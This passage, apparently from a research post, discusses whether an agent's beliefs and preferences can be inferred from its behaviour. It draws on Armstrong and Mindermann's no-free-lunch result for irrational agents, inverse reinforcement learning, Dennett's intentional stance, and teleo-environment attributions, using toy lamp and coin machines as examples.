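Another comment on the post points out that financial traders make a similar exchange between probability and value. Suppose an investor thinks a market crash is 10% likely and expects a dollar to be worth twice as much to her after a crash as without one. Ignoring interest, she would pay about 18 cents for a contract that pays a dollar after a crash. Someone who valued every dollar equally and thought a crash was 18% likely would pay the same. Traders price contracts with adjusted probabilities like this, which they call the risk-neutral measure.

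A third commenter doubted that any of this shows that probability and utility are inseparable. The physicist E. T. Jaynes derived the laws of probability from requirements on consistent reasoning, before introducing utility. This is a good reason to think belief and preference are different, but it doesn't help an observer who sees only an agent's choices tell the two apart.

### When the agent may be irrational

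Both machines maximize expected utility, but people often don't, so an observer must also infer how well a person turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent this ability as a planner $p$, a rule that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. The planner contains all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows the policy $\pi$ and the dynamics perfectly must still find a planner and a reward function for which $p(R) = \pi$.

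Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that, for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return $\pi$. Here are four ways to explain the aiming machine, which always leaves the lamp on:

| What it wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Light | It chooses the best action |
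| Darkness | It chooses the worst action |
| Nothing | It follows the aiming machine's rule whatever the reward |
| To do exactly what the aiming machine does | It takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward |

An assistant who wants to help the machine can't tell from the machine's behaviour whether to leave the lamp on or off. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the greatest possible loss. Leaving the lamp on risks the whole loss, while tossing a coin results in half of it on average, whichever the machine prefers.

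The usual remedy is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and reward. They argue that this doesn't help, in four steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no suitable pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A short program can turn the policy into the third or fourth explanation in the table, so these are almost as simple as any pair can be.
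3. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy the same and adds very little length. An agent that wants light and plans well is therefore about as simple as one that wants darkness and plans badly.
4. The explanation that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the simplest ones.

The first three steps hold for any reasonable programming language, though someone could design a language that makes a favoured explanation short. The fourth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgments. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of a person has to specify how strong this bias is in each situation, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures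 also disagree about what is rational, and even one person's view can change from one occasion to another.

Critics have replied that a similar argument would apply to physics. An empty starting state and a law that lists everything that happens would explain the history of the universe, yet physicists still expect simplicity to lead them to better laws. Also, a reasonable account of a person, even if complex, might be the shortest way to generate that person's behaviour. In that case, an explanation built from the policy could not be much simpler.

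This is a strong objection to the fourth step, because showing that an explanation is complex doesn't show that a simpler one exists. It is much weaker against the third. A program that chooses the largest number in a list is about as long as one that chooses the smallest, so we can't use simplicity to determine which one an agent uses.

A better answer to the third step is that wanting something normally includes being disposed to bring it about. If a machine reliably lights the lamp under every wiring, it is a misuse of the word "want" to say that the machine wants darkness and always fails. This rules out agents that fail completely at what they want, but not ordinary failures. Someone who means to exercise but watches television every evening may have a weak preference for exercise or a bad habit of planning. A common method for inferring preferences from choices assumes that people choose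 better options more often and that their mistakes are random. Because this person makes the same choice every evening, we would conclude by this method that they prefer television.

An observer could also ask the person, but a statement such as "I wish I exercised more" is itself behaviour, and it helps only if the observer assumes that it is sincere and well informed. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions about what people probably want and what counts as roughly rational. They conclude that people must share some of these, since people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. This seems right, and it makes the result less discouraging. The observer needs a few assumptions that the behaviour doesn't supply, but can learn a lot from the behaviour after making them.

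### Watching the agent under other dynamics

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguish two reasons why several reward functions may fit the same behaviour. The first is harmless, because adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the best choice. The second is that the observer may have seen the agent in too few environments. If a lamp's switch can produce only red or blue, an agent's choice doesn't show how it ranks green. The observer can find out by rewiring the switch to produce green, and watching an optimal agent under every possible dynamics removes this kind of ambiguity.

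The solution requires the agent to be optimal and to know the dynamics in each case. The deluded machine leaves its lamp dark in a crossed room, so an observer who assumes that it knows the wiring will conclude that it wants darkness. More experiments don't correct this if the observer keeps that assumption. They also can't rule out an agent that wants darkness and always plans badly, because under any dynamics it makes the same choices as a competent agent that wants light.

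Controlling what the agent believes is more promising. Suppose the experimenter announces the chance of straight wiring, and both machines adopt that number as their belief. As the announced chance rises from zero, the partial machine switches from "down" to "up" at 20%, where the chance of straight wiring times 4 equals the chance of crossed wiring times 1. The confident machine switches at 50%. From these switching points, the experimenter can infer each machine's stakes and then work out what it believed before the announcement.

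But the confident machine might treat the announcement as new evidence and combine it with what it already believed. Its original odds were 4 to 1 in favour of straight wiring. An announced chance of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying the two gives even odds, so this machine also changes at 20%. The experimenter therefore can't tell it from the partial machine. To learn about an agent's preferences, the experimenter must know how its beliefs respond to what it is told.

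One way to infer an agent's beliefs is to fix its preferences first. In Richens and colleagues' setup, the experimenter does this by giving the agent its goals. If the agent has its own goals, an observer doesn't start with that knowledge. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes the general difficulty that inferring preferences from choices requires knowing the agent's beliefs, while inferring beliefs requires knowing what the agent values.

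### The intentional stance

Dennett's intentional stance avoids the circle by starting with assumptions about both beliefs and desires. As jbkjr (2021) explains in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the observer treats a system as rational, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For a person, the observer starts by assuming that they believe the truths they care about and have had a chance to learn, and that they have common desires such as food, comfort and survival. These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though Dennett offers them as a method of prediction.

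Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics to predict a system, and the design stance, which assumes that the system will do what its designer intended. Someone using a computer normally takes the design stance, but would need the physical stance to predict what happens if the computer falls into liquid helium.

In Dennett's view, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts what it does. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics. They would not need to attribute beliefs to us, but without doing so they would miss a real pattern in our behavior. How well the stance predicts behavior is therefore a matter of fact, even though observers can choose whether to use it.

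This view also explains why thermostats are borderline cases. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it makes its internal state a belief about temperature. If the thermostat could see the room and had several ways of detecting heat, fewer interpretations would fit. Dennett accepts that some disagreements between interpretations will remain even for people, and that in those cases there is no fact about exactly what the person believes or wants.

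In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau and colleagues choose between stances by using Bayes' rule to calculate how likely a system is to be an agent or a device, given its behaviour. They describe a device by a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by the goal it optimizes.

A simplified version works for the three-colour lamp and its 729 possible rules. Suppose that a device is equally likely to follow any of the rules, and that an agent always produces its favourite colour, which is equally likely to be any of the three. The probability that a machine produces red under every wiring is then 1/729 if it is a device and 1/3 if it is an agent. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, seeing this result makes the odds 243 to 1 in favour of an agent.

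The result depends on which goals are listed. If the goals include "follow exactly this rule" for each of the 729 rules, all equally likely, the behaviour has the same probability under both hypotheses, so it provides no evidence. The calculation therefore measures how well a system fits the goals that the observer considered plausible beforehand.

### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

The observer might learn more by looking at how a system's internal state changes. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) defines a machine as a set of internal states, a set of inputs, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. An interpretation assigns each internal state a belief, which is a probability distribution over something hidden. It also includes a model of how the hidden thing changes and produces inputs. The interpretation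 is consistent if the belief assigned to the machine's new state is always the one Bayes' rule gives after the latest input.

One example is a counter that stores only how many more heads than tails it has received. We can interpret the count as a belief about which of two coins is being tossed, one that lands heads two-thirds of the time and one that lands heads a third of the time. If the odds start even, each head doubles the odds of the first coin and each tail halves them, so a count of 3 means odds of 8 to 1, or an 89% belief that it is the first coin. But if the two coins land heads three-quarters and a quarter of the time, each head triples the odds, and the same count means a belief of 96%. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing inside the counter favours either one.

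The requirement excludes some interpretations. In a system with finitely many states and inputs, an interpretation can be non-trivial only if some inputs make some changes of state impossible. A counter that could jump to any number after any input couldn't be learning in this sense. But a consistent belief can still be false, because the definition doesn't refer to the real source of the inputs.

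*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends this approach to goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent receives rewards but can't see the state directly. The paper defines an agent as a system together with a POMDP, where the system's states have a consistent interpretation as beliefs about the hidden state and its actions are optimal given those beliefs. The goal needn't exist anywhere in the physical system, and the actions need to be optimal only in the environment that the system "believes" in.

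This still doesn't separate beliefs from preferences. Suppose the counter also prints a verdict about which of the first two coins it has. It prints "mostly tails" until heads lead by more than two, and "mostly heads" after that. It could have started with even odds but value a correct verdict of "mostly tails" four times as much as a correct "mostly heads". Or it could value both equally but have started with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of tails. Either way, its beliefs follow Bayes' rule and its verdicts are optimal. If we know every change in the counter's internal state, we can tell how its beliefs should change, but not what odds it started with.

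### A goal for every policy

McGregor and colleagues instead ignore the inside of the system. They assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to every sequence of inputs. The observer then attributes to it a teleo-environment, an imagined environment with a signal for success. The attribution is permissible if the system's policy maximizes the probability of succeeding at least once in that environment. The teleo-environment represents both what the system believes about the world and what it is trying to achieve.

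Every system has at least one permissible attribution, because every policy is optimal in an environment where success is certain. A companion paper proves the stronger result that some attribution makes a policy the only optimal one if and only if the policy is deterministic. To construct such an attribution, the observer imagines an environment in which any departure from the policy permanently rules out success. Like the rock's preference for lying still, a goal attributed this way is easy to find but doesn't explain anything.

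The coin machine shows why randomness matters. If the coin is part of the machine, the machine's behaviour is a mixture of two deterministic policies. Whenever the mixture is optimal, both of those policies are too, so the mixture can't be the only optimal policy. If the coin is outside the machine and the machine observes it, the machine's policy is deterministic and is the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment.

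McGregor and colleagues also ask how attributed beliefs should change with experience. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step but can't tell whether it did. Action A would now bring a second success if the first step succeeded, and action B would bring a first success if it failed. An agent that wants to succeed at least once should choose B, because a second success adds nothing.

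An observer can explain this choice by saying that the agent is 90% sure it has already succeeded and doesn't care about succeeding again. The observer can also say that the agent wants to succeed from now on and is certain it is in the environment where B works. McGregor and colleagues show that an observer can always make both kinds of attribution to an optimal agent without limits on its memory or computation. In the second kind, the agent updates both on what it observes and on the assumption that it hasn't succeeded yet. They call this value-laden filtering, since the goal affects the belief.

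These definitions specify which attributions are consistent, but McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which of these are better. They suspect that the answer depends partly on limits to what a system can compute. A person who believes that there are seven biscuits in a jar may not have worked out that the number squared is 49, even though both statements describe the same jar. Delays and errors might reveal which form a belief takes, but an ideally rational agent's choices would not.

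### Frames and mechanisms

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), David Abel and colleagues argue more generally that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, a set of prior choices about how to describe the system. They support this by arguing that four properties earlier writers considered essential to agency each depend on the frame: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having goals, and adapting.

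The lamp and the thermostat illustrate all four. The thermostat's boundary and the source of its output depend on whether one includes its designer in the system. The fixed machine's goals depend on which orderings count, and the coin machine's adaptation depends on whether the observer records the coin.

Some frame-dependent descriptions are still better than others. In physics, a train's speed depends on what it is measured against, but observers using different frames can convert their measurements and agree about when two trains will meet. Similarly, observers can disagree about the beliefs and stakes of the partial and confident machines, but they must agree on the ratio of the products of belief and stake, because that ratio determines the machines' choices. Each machine's behaviour therefore reveals a fact about its beliefs and preferences together, not about either alone.

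A machine's mechanism can sometimes settle what its behavior leaves open. Suppose a technician opens the partial machine and finds one register containing 50% and another containing the values 4 and 1. Inspectors' reports change the first register but never the second, so by Smith's test the first holds a belief and the second a preference. The machine also uses the 50% for unrelated tasks, such as deciding whether to order parts for a crossed switch. The alternative description, with 80% and equal stakes, predicts the same switch positions but doesn't match the contents of the registers.

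Other mechanisms contain no such division. A machine could store only the products, 2 and 0.5, and multiply them by the likelihood of each new report. It would choose as the other two do, but nothing inside it would be a belief rather than a preference. Demski similarly suggests that an agent could have an expected value for each event without having a utility function. The question of what such a machine believes about the wiring has no answer, at least while it has only one task. If it had many tasks, it would need a separate pair of products for each and would have to update them all after every report, so storing one shared probability would take less memory and computation.

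A system's inner workings also matter for predicting what it will do in new conditions. In the discussion of jbkjr's post, Rohin Shah argues that the intentional stance's success in familiar situations doesn't show that it will work in unfamiliar ones. Showing that requires other evidence, such as how the system works inside. Jbkjr agrees, but thinks this concerns why the stance works, not what agency is. Another commenter, Chris Leong, thinks a system's inner workings are part of what people mean by an agent. A metal ball moved by a hidden magnet may seem to have goals, but few people would call it an agent after finding the magnet.

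Even a complete description of the mechanism needs interpretation. In an exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of a human brain would reveal a person's preferences, and guessed that one would also need a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from the model. Such a rule is easy to state for the machine with two registers, and hard to dispute, but a brain may be harder to divide into beliefs and preferences. Dennett distinguishes the pattern of beliefs and desires in a person's behaviour from a matching pattern inside the brain, and says that one can doubt the second without doubting the first. If the matching parts exist, a neuroscientist might be able to show whether the person who never exercises has a weak desire or a bad plan. If the brain stores something closer to the products of beliefs and desires, there may be no further fact to find.
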